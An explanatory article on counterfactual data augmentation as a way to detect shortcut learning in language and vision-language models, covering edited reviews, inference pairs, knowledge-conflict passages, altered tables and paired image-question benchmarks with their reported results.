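# Counterfactual data augmentation as a test of shortcut learning in language and vision-language models

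## What a shortcut is and how a changed input can reveal one

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of a dataset's examples to the dataset, each changed just enough to make a different answer correct. Researchers use the resulting counterfactually augmented data to test whether a machine-learning model bases its answers on the right evidence, and sometimes to train it to do so. They apply the method to language models, which take in and produce text, and to vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text together and answer in text. Each kind of input, such as text or images, is called a modality.

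A model can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a yellow banana, asks what colour the banana is, and gets the answer "yellow". This correct answer does not show whether the model located the banana and registered its colour, or produced the answer that usually goes with the words "colour" and "banana" without using the photograph. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) give this example in *RUBi* and point out that the second route is much easier to learn when most bananas in the training data are yellow.

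If we recolour the banana green and ask the question again, a model that relies on the image will answer "green", while one that relies on what bananas usually look like will still answer "yellow". The edited picture is a counterfactual version of the input, changed as little as possible so that a different answer becomes correct. "Yellow" is the prior answer, the one that general knowledge or a dataset's regularities suggest without the evidence. Both models would answer correctly for the original picture, but the prior answer is wrong for the edited one, so the edit distinguishes them.

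The factual version is the unedited side of the comparison. It is often the original input, but it can also be a remade copy for which the original answer is still correct. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to count the legs of animals, including a three-legged peacock. They made the pictures of ordinary animals with the same image generator as the altered ones. Otherwise, a model might have done worse on the three-legged peacocks merely because those pictures were synthetic.

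Inputs have to be edited because natural counterexamples are rare. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed workers a question, a photograph and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one of the 24 for which the answer would be different. The workers reported that they could not do this for 22% of the questions. A typical question was about the colour of bananas.

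A model may be able to recall an answer without doing so. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects and asked three VLMs questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" LLaVA-Next answered correctly for 81.7% of the recoloured objects and 82.1% of the ordinary ones. They also asked questions such as "What color are most strawberries?", where the correct answer is "red" whatever the picture shows. On these, LLaVA-Next's accuracy fell from 84.2% with ordinary pictures to 37.9% with recoloured ones, because the model tended to report the colour in the picture. The wording of the question therefore determines which answer is correct. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which uses the same images, distinguishes the two kinds of question with the words "here" and "usually".

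### Three tasks and their regularities

A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on the usual data without using the evidence that the task's designers intended models to use. One example is answering "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. Much of the research on shortcuts concerns three tasks.

In sentiment classification, a model labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. If a dataset's reviews of one genre happen to be mostly favourable, the model can use the genre's name as a clue, even though the name expresses no opinion about the film.

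In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock entails that at least three people are on the dock. It contradicts the statement that she is not taking money for any of her sticks, and it leaves open whether she sells them to help provide for her family. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to do this task. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier that never saw the premise, and it labelled about 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, where always giving the most common label would score 34%. The paid workers who wrote the hypotheses had developed habits,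 such as often using "no" or "nobody" to contradict a premise.

Language models that write such sentences leave similar clues, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Some newer datasets may contain fewer of these clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection about Southeast Asian culture, two models that saw only the hypothesis had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. But a model can also get a low F1 by giving nearly every pair the same label, which weakens this evidence.

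In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. Goyal and colleagues noted that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%. This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when the picture showed one.

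### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

The usual way to evaluate a model is to collect one large set of examples, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. The split guards against memorised answers but not shortcuts, because any regularities in the collection will appear in both parts. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in an entailed hypothesis in either the training set or the test set, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) observed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*.

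In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy example, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by the shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by the position. Testing on any number of new pictures generated the same way cannot show which rule the network uses, because all three give the same answers. The network did well on such pictures, but it dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and object, so it had learned to go by position.

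An ordinary test may even favor models that use the shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that, for a class of regression models, there is a trade-off between learning spurious correlations and the error on data from the same source, so some reliance on the shortcut can lower that error. A developer who picks the model with the best test score may therefore pick one that relies on the shortcut.

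### What makes a feature spurious

Researchers commonly call the clue behind a shortcut a spurious feature, where a feature is any property of the input, such as a word or a background. Statistics alone cannot identify spurious features, because training treats every association with the label (the correct answer attached to an example) as equally good. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, instead define them causally. They call a feature spurious if changing it alone would not change the correct label.

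*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

Eisenstein also gives a simple example of how such a correlation arises. Every review is about pizza or sushi and is either positive or negative. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the total, and the other two combinations each make up (1 − α)/4, where α lies between −1 and 1. Half of all reviews are about pizza, and (1 + α)/2 of those are positive. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever a review contains the word "pizza" correctly labels 90% of pizza reviews in a town where α = 0.8, but only 10% in a town where α = −0.8. In both towns, replacing "pizza"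 with "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the condition a model must meet to be free of such a dependence. Let Z be the property that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

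To make a counterfactual version of an input, an editor changes what determines the label and leaves the rest alone. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains why this exposes a shortcut. Both versions contain the same spurious features, so a model that relies only on those features must give both the same answer. Because the correct answers differ, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong.

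The causal reading does not cover every shortcut. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared the name of a film's director with the word "not". Changing the director's name in a review does not change the sentiment, so the name is spurious. But deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a competent reader must consider it. They distinguish the two features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. The director's name is low on both, while negation is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears is a shortcut, even though negation is not spurious in the causal sense.

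To catch that rule, a tester has to keep the "not" and change something else, and the new material can cause errors of its own. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with another clue of the same type, the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs that share most of their words but in which the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. The model was right on 56.2% of such pairs in a purpose-built challenge set and 93.6% in an ordinary dataset, so the estimate of how much it relied on overlap depended heavily on where the sentences came from.

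Few researchers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12, about 4%, used it. More often a correlation counted as spurious because it would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or would not be used by a human (18%). These criteria can conflict. The height of the tide predicts how bright the night is, since the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is stable and a forecaster could well use it. Eisenstein seems right to conclude that somebody who knows the task has to decide which features ought to matter, because no calculation on the data can settle it. Someone who makes a counterfactual edit, such as painting the banana green,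 has already made that decision.

### Edits that change the answer, edits that do not, and adversarial edits

Repainting the wall behind the banana doesn't change the correct answer, "yellow". Testers use edits like this to check that a model's answer doesn't change when it shouldn't. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues included many of them in CheckList, a testing method modelled on software engineering, which they presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They swapped place names in tweets to airlines, for example "Cuba" for "Canada", which should not affect the sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these tests and Microsoft's failed 7.0%.

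A model that outputs "yellow" for every question about bananas will pass any test that changes only the colour of the wall behind the banana, because its answer never changes. Only an edit that changes the correct answer, such as making the banana green, can reveal this shortcut. Other shortcuts can be revealed by an edit that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, a model that outputs the most common colour in the picture may be right about a close-up of a green banana but wrong once the wall colour changes.

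An adversarial edit, by contrast, is one that someone searches for because it makes a particular model fail, usually while the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, inserted distracting sentences into paragraphs that models had to answer questions about. The sentences were not meant to mislead a human reader, but the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Gardner and colleagues call such examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their own contrast sets, which are small groups of closely related test inputs, typically with different correct answers. Experts write contrast sets without consulting a model, so that one model's quirks do not shape the test.

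The way testers select edits affects what a score means. If someone tries a hundred edits and keeps only the five that a model gets wrong, the model's failure rate on those five is 100%, but that rate doesn't measure how often the model fails on edits of that kind. The same is true of a test with images of green bananas if the tester discards every image that the model gets right.

### Testing and training

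Pairs of factual and counterfactual versions can serve as test questions or as training examples. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite film reviews and inference pairs, and used the resulting pairs for both purposes. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets for testing, reasoning that a model trained on similar sets could learn simple rules peculiar to them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* describes how annotators told to rewrite inference examples without negation may settle on some other habitual wording, which then becomes a new shortcut. If a VLM trains on recoloured bananas and then does well on more bananas from the same editing tool, it may have learned to look at the colour, or it may have learned that a certain unnatural texture in the peel means "not yellow".

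Even when a model has had no such training, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power." A wrong answer on an edited input shows that the model departs from the correct rule on that input, but a set of right answers cannot confirm that it follows the rule, because no annotator can write and label every input near the original.

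## Rewriting text so that a different answer becomes correct

Recolouring one object in a photograph can change the correct answer to a question about it. In a film review, dozens of words may express the writer's opinion, and an editor has to change enough of them to reverse that opinion. Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make these edits. Researchers who build automatic editors still compare their results with the workers' edits.

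### Editing by hand

The researchers drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the IMDb film-review dataset, excluding the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to reverse its sentiment, keep the text coherent and change nothing else. The researchers read every revision, rejected those that failed, and kept one per review at random. This gave 2,440 pairs, with 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

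Some workers replaced only the evaluative words. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others kept the words of praise but undercut them. One changed a review that called the hidden world of Atlantis "fantastic" to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic".

Two people who follow the same instructions rarely make the same edit. When two people edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the words that at least one of them replaced or added to. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16% for the longest reviews. The instruction to change "as little as possible" therefore doesn't determine a single counterfactual version, and one editor may keep a shortcut word that another removes.

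Natural language inference has two texts to edit, a premise and a hypothesis, and three possible labels. For each of 2,500 pairs from SNLI, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the two labels that had been incorrect. In a separate task, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice. Three other workers then checked each label.

In one pair, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which the premise contradicts. In another pair, the premise describes an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair in a crowd, and the hypothesis is that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, so that it neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

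The final inference data had 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for tuning and 1,600 for testing, half with new premises and half with new hypotheses. Workers spent about five minutes revising a review and four revising a sentence, and earned 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check. Collecting all the data cost $10,778.14, a little under a dollar for each revised text the researchers kept.

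### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on these reviews. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up a learned weight for each word and ignores word order. A Bi-LSTM, a neural network common at the time, reads the words in sequence in both directions. BERT, an early language model, had learned from a large body of general text before it was trained on the reviews. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the original and revised test reviews.

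| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

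After training on original reviews, the SVM scored 51.0% on the revised ones, about the same as chance. If it had relied only on words that the workers left unchanged, it would have given each revised review the same label as the original, and so been right only in the 20% of cases where it was wrong about the original. The higher score means that it did respond to many of the edits, but that the unchanged words often outweighed them. The words it weighted most heavily included "romantic" and "lives" as positive, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as negative.

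The researchers also measured how well those remaining words predict sentiment. They removed the edited passages from the original training reviews, trained models on what was left and tested them on complete reviews. The SVM reached 57.8% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining words do predict sentiment modestly. BERT scored 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

BERT also lost only about 5 points on the revised reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped, because the spurious patterns may not have held in the larger body of text used for it. Even in these 2019 results, the models that failed badly were those that had learned English only from a small set of reviews.

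Training on revised reviews alone produced the opposite failure. A worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place, so a classifier trained only on revisions can learn to associate "horror" with positive reviews. The SVM trained this way scored 91.2% on revised reviews, compared with 80.0% on originals when trained on the same number of originals. The revised reviews may be easier to classify, since the words workers most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

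Combining the original and revised reviews removes the clue. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 negative originals and 40 positive ones, and no worker edits it. The revised versions then add 100 positive reviews and 40 negative ones that contain the word. In the combined set, "horror" appears in 140 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts sentiment. The SVM's accuracy on revised reviews rose to 87.3% when it was trained on the combined set. The size of that set doesn't explain the gain, because an SVM trained on 3,400 originals reached only 54.3%. Later researchers disputed how far such gains extend to unedited text.

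### Why both inference sentences need revising

A model that takes two inputs can go wrong by ignoring one of them. After training on about 500,000 original SNLI pairs, BERT correctly labelled 90.4% of original test pairs, 74.3% of pairs with a revised hypothesis, and only 54.3% of pairs with a revised premise.

The two kinds of revision differ in their effect on a model that sees only the hypothesis. When a worker rewrites only the premise, the model's input doesn't change, so it must give the same answer. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revisions, because each has a new label. If it was wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of the two revisions. A hypothesis-only model with an accuracy of *a* on the original pairs should therefore score (1 − *a*)/2 on the revised premises.

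Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on hypotheses alone, and it labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. The formula predicts 15.5% accuracy on the pairs with revised premises, and the model scored 15.4%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.6%.

The same model, which reads only the hypothesis, scored 53.2% on revised hypotheses, evidently because the new sentences contain some of the same giveaway words as the old ones. A test made only of revised hypotheses would therefore have made a model that ignores the premise look moderately competent. Such a test would, however, expose a model that reads only the premise, because that model must give the same answer to every hypothesis paired with the same premise.

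BERT's 54.3% is far above 15.4%, so it used the premise to some extent. A shortcut may not explain the whole 36-point drop, either. Some revised premises are strange, such as one about a bicycle competition "for people above 7 ft", and BERT reached only 66.3% on revised premises even after training on 3,300 of them. After that training, it scored 50.6% on the original pairs. When the researchers trained it on originals and both kinds of revision together, 8,300 pairs in all, it scored 73.5% on originals and 64.6% on revised premises. When trained on the same number of original pairs alone, it scored 77.8% and 44.6%, so the combined set raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on originals by about 4.

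### Editing by machine

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) automated the rewriting in *AutoCAD* to avoid paying people again for every new dataset. They first trained a classifier on the original data and calculated how strongly its score for the correct label responds to a small change in the numbers that represent each word. They blanked out the words with the strongest response and had a second model, T5, fill the gaps to fit a new label. During training, they penalised T5 for restoring the original words when they had given it a different label. Finally, they filtered the results with the classifier. The program produced "The men riding horses" as a contradictory hypothesis from a pair of sentences about men riding bicycles.

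This method is partly circular because the classifier that selects the decisive words was trained on the same data as any model under test. It may therefore select the words that a shortcut relies on and leave the real evidence unchanged. Wen and colleagues try to limit the problem by editing only examples that the classifier labels correctly, but the classifier can also use a shortcut to reach the correct label. They compared its selections with words that people had marked as decisive and found an F1 of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

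Large language models can do the whole edit from a written instruction. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) gave six models the most similar human-edited example and told them to find the words that determine the label, think of replacements and insert them. They compared the results with edits by Kaushik's workers. An edit counted as successful if a separately trained classifier assigned it the intended label.

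On film reviews, GPT-4 succeeded 94.0% of the time and the workers 85.7%, but GPT-4's changes amounted to 29% of the review's length and the workers' to 14%. Llama 2 70B succeeded 93.5% of the time by making more changes than the review had words, in effect writing a new review. Success rates were lower on inference. When editing premises, the workers succeeded 59.1% of the time, GPT-4 57.1%, and the other five models between 27% and 41%.

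The classifier agreed with only 59.1% of the labels on the workers' revised premises, even though other people had already checked that those labels were right. This casts doubt on the measure, because many of the apparent failures must be the classifier's mistakes, much like BERT's on the same kind of sentence. When a machine-written premise fails the check, the error may come from either the editor or the classifier.

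The choice of editor can also change the result of a test. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports one classifier's accuracy on SNLI pairs rewritten by different language models. Accuracy was 86.3% on the original pairs, 80.6% on GPT-4o's versions, 73.0% on GPT-4's, 57.4% on GPT-3.5's and 48.6% on Llama 2 13B's, so the drop ranged from 6 to 38 points. The weaker editors probably made more edits that didn't produce the intended label, and a correct answer to such an example counts as an error because it is scored against that label. On film reviews, accuracy was slightly higher on GPT-4o's versions (95.4%) than on the originals (93.4%).

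*Truth or Twist?* (2025) includes an example of an edit with an unclear label. Llama 3 70B had to turn a sports story into a business story. It inserted terms such as "stock market" and "National Exchange" into a sentence that was still about a baseball game and the pitcher Randy Johnson. A model that answers "sports" may therefore be correct, even though the edit was meant to change the answer to "business".

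Edits to factual passages leave less room for such failures, because the editing model doesn't have to identify which words express an opinion or infer what a premise implies. *COFFEQA* (2026), which uses rewritten passages to train question-answering models, gives the editing model a question, a passage, the old answer and a new one. The model's instructions are to replace the old answer wherever it occurs, adjust any words that depend on it grammatically and leave everything else unchanged.

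### Small edits and looser rewrites

Small edits can be clumsy, and some leave the answer unchanged. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a positive comment on a video game. The comment begins with "Unfortunately", because the writer had to rent a console to play, but ends with the writer eager to buy the game for another console. An earlier program that swaps words for their antonyms changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the comment positive.

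Howard and colleagues allowed freer rewrites. They extracted the things a sentence is about, such as "film" or "source material", and left out the words of judgement. They then generated new text with a version of the language model GPT-2 further trained only on text of the opposite sentiment, using a search procedure that favours sentences containing the extracted terms. In one variant, GPT-2 started from the original's first word; in another, which stayed closer to the original, it started from the longest opening stretch that expressed no sentiment. For the comment about the game, the closer variant kept most of the text and ended with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

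The looser sentences read more smoothly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 12.7 for the closer variant, 19.3 for human edits and 65.6 for the antonym program. The looser sentences were also much further from the originals, with an average edit distance of 48 for the closer variant and 89 for the other variant, compared with 20 for human edits.

These rewrites worked fairly well as training data. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on original sentences scored 86.9% on the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues' experts wrote for film reviews. Adding the closer variant raised this to 90.9%, and adding human edits raised it to 95.2%. On Amazon product reviews, the human edits had no advantage, as the three scores were 90.4%, 92.2% and 92.0%. Some resemblance to the original helped even for training. When Howard and colleagues compared the most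 and least similar rewrites of the same sentences, the most similar led to a score of 89.3% on the contrast sets and the least similar to 88.4%.

The looser rewrites are much less suitable for testing. Howard and colleagues checked 50 of them without knowing the intended labels, and found that only about half of the closer variant's sentences had changed sentiment. They concluded that such text could not be used as a test unless people labelled it first. Even with correct labels, if two versions differ in most of their words, a model that gets one right and the other wrong may be reacting to any of the differences. A small edit is a better test because it leaves fewer possible explanations for the error.

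### Passages that contradict what a model has learned

Current language models learn from far more text than one collection of film reviews, so the habits of a single dataset's writers matter less. Their shortcut is more often recall, in which a model answers a question about a passage from facts it learned in training. Researchers detect this by changing a fact in the passage so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as with the green banana.

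Early results differed widely on how often models follow an edited passage instead of the answer they remember. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues swapped names in a passage in 2021. When Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages arguing for the new answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Swapping only the names can leave a passage that still fits the old fact better than the new one, so the smallest edit is not always the most convincing.

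In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) examined whether the task also matters. To establish what each model would answer from memory, they asked it in several wordings whether each candidate answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages by editing the agreeing ones. In an example from its instructions, the US Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, whereas the plausible passages give 1892 and 1894. Two language models checked that each passage led to its intended answer.

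When instructed to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open-weight model, fell further, from 87.4% to 41.6%. But these gaps probably overstate how much the models rely on memory. GPT-4o was instructed to make the passages as implausible as possible and to remove any explanations, so the versions differ in more than the answer, and a model may reject a nonsensical passage without recalling a particular fact.

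Sun and colleagues then reversed the instructions, telling the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. It now relied too much on the passage, although it had relied on it too little under the original instructions. When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradictions made little difference, and some models did slightly better with implausible passages.

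Tables allow cleaner edits than prose, because a program can change a value and recalculate the correct answer. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, started from a database of football players, clubs and transfers. In a second version, they reassigned facts such as capitals, stadiums and citizenships among the entries but kept the structure and the records of games and transfers unchanged. They wrote 214 question templates and used each on both databases, without telling the models which one they were seeing.

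The questions have three levels of difficulty. The easiest require reading one row of one database table. The next require following a link, for example from a player to a country and from the country to its capital. The hardest require working out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's last transfer before a given date. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the ten models, first on the original database and then on the altered one.

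| Model | One table | Linked tables | Several steps | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 | 95.8 / 92.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 | 90.2 / 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 | 84.1 / 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 | 68.2 / 43.5 |

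GPT-5.4-Mini read altered cells perfectly but lost 10 points when it had to follow links and 19 when it had to reason over several steps. The other three models lost the most points on linked tables. Wang and Liu point out that a model with low accuracy on the original database has fewer points to lose. The groups are also small, and GPT-5.4-Mini's 19-point loss corresponds to 14 of 74 questions. All ten models are small or inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

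An accuracy drop alone doesn't prove that the models recalled the real facts. Wang and Liu read the explanations given with the changed answers and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge instead of the table. They did not count how often the wrong answer was the real-world one, or ask the questions without the tables to see what the models already knew. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) reports a similar pattern. On questions that require combining a new premise with stored facts, the models often used the stored facts alone.

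Another difficulty is that a language model often marks the answers. Wang and Liu used GPT-4o, gave it the correct answer and the supporting rows, and revised its instructions after checking samples by hand. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own knowledge sometimes influenced its marking. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the passage recommended motor oil. The response correctly reported what the passage said, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. This bias lowers scores only on the altered versions, which is the same pattern that appears when the tested model answers from memory.

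Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, measured how large that effect can be. They gave nine open-weight models short factual records about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences that stated the same facts. They had altered some of the records by replacing names, places or dates with others of the same type. The language model Kimi K3 then rated how faithful each sentence was to its record, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true records and 4.44 for altered ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same sentences, the difference was 0.18 instead of 0.05, but its ratings agreed less well with human ratings. Kimi K3 also rated sentences higher than people did, by 0.35 points for true records and 0.16 for altered ones, so even the 0.05 difference may come from how it rated them.

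Models sometimes restore the real fact. Given a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. But most of the records concerned obscure local matters, and a model cannot fall back on a fact it has never learned. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort records into true, altered and invented ones, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Working from the altered records was also close to copying, which caused little trouble in the experiments of Sun and colleagues either. GPT-5.4-Mini made no mistakes when it only had to read one altered row.

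## Changing the image or the words, one at a time

A model that answers questions about photographs can rely on only the photograph or only the question, just as an inference model can rely on only the premise or only the hypothesis. Changing a banana in the photograph from yellow to green reveals a model that relies only on the question. But a model that ignores the question and always names the colour of the largest object could be right about both bananas. To detect that shortcut, the tester has to keep the photograph the same and change the question.

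The full design varies both the image and the question. A tester combines two images with two questions, chosen so that changing either one alone changes the answer. The table shows one such group of four image-question pairs, with the answers of three imaginary models. The text-only model answers as if bananas are always yellow. The image-only model answers "yes" to any question about the first image and "no" to any question about the second.

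| Picture | Question | Correct answer | Text-only model | Image-only model | Model using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | Is the banana yellow? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow banana | Is the banana green? | no | no | yes | no |
| Green banana | Is the banana yellow? | no | yes | no | no |
| Green banana | Is the banana green? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Number correct | | | 2 | 2 | 4 |

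Any fixed rule that uses only one input gets exactly two out of four right here. A text-only model gives the same answer to a question for both pictures, and an image-only model gives the same answer to both questions about a picture, so each is right in one of the two cases. Random guessing also averages two out of four, so testers often count only the groups in which a model gets all four right. Both one-input models score 0% on that measure, and guessing scores 1/16, or about 6%.

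*NaturalBench* (2024) builds such groups from ordinary photographs. It starts with pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, assigned to each other's captions. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions whose answers should differ between the photographs. Two people answered every question for each photograph, and *NaturalBench* kept only the cases where both chose the expected answer. People got all four answers right in 92.1% of groups, OpenAI's o3 in 55.1% and GPT-4o in 39.6%.

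Many of these errors come from a general preference for certain answers, such as "yes". The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the two possible answers and made it choose a different one for each photograph. The share of questions it got right for both photographs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Guessing would also improve under this rule, from 25% to 50%. Even so, GPT-4o's probabilities usually reflected the relevant difference between the photographs, including in many cases where its ordinary answers were the same.

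A tester can also assemble groups from an existing benchmark. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) describes randomly drawing two questions about two different images from each of 19 categories, to give two "yes" and two "no" answers. Random pairing takes little work, but it doesn't guarantee that a statement true of one picture is false of the other.

Changing both inputs together is less useful for testing, because a model could follow the new words without using the new picture. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (Liu, Ma and Ling, 2025) changes both to make training data from illustrated tweets. ChatGPT rewrote each tweet to express a different feeling about a person or thing it mentioned, and an image editor altered the picture to keep it consistent with the new words, for example by changing a facial expression.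 On one of the paper's two datasets, a text-only classifier labelled 74.2% of the tweets correctly, and the paper's best model, which used both inputs, labelled 80.8% correctly.

### Similar photographs with different answers

Goyal and colleagues changed only the image. In 2016 they considered it impossible to edit the details of a real photograph so that the answer changed, although earlier researchers had done this with clipart scenes. For each question, they instead had workers choose from the 24 existing photographs that an image-classification network represented most like the original. The question had to make sense for the chosen photograph and have a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the photograph had to include a woman.

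Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one. For some photographs, this answer still matched the one for the original image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original VQA dataset.

The researchers paired photographs question by question because even in a dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall, a model could predict the answer from a question's opening words. In the original data, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing".

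Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the original data and tested them on both the original and the balanced validation sets. The best model, MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.36% on the original set and 54.22% on the balanced one. A model that saw only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. MCB's lead over the question-only model was about 12 points on the original set and 13 on the balanced one, so the image helped MCB about as much on both.

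The six-point drop understates the loss on the new photographs, because more than half of the balanced set consists of the original photographs, on which the models' scores don't change. Given the sizes of the two parts, the estimated accuracy on the new photographs alone is about 46% for MCB and 33% for the question-only model. The losses were largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. It lost about three points on questions with other kinds of answers.

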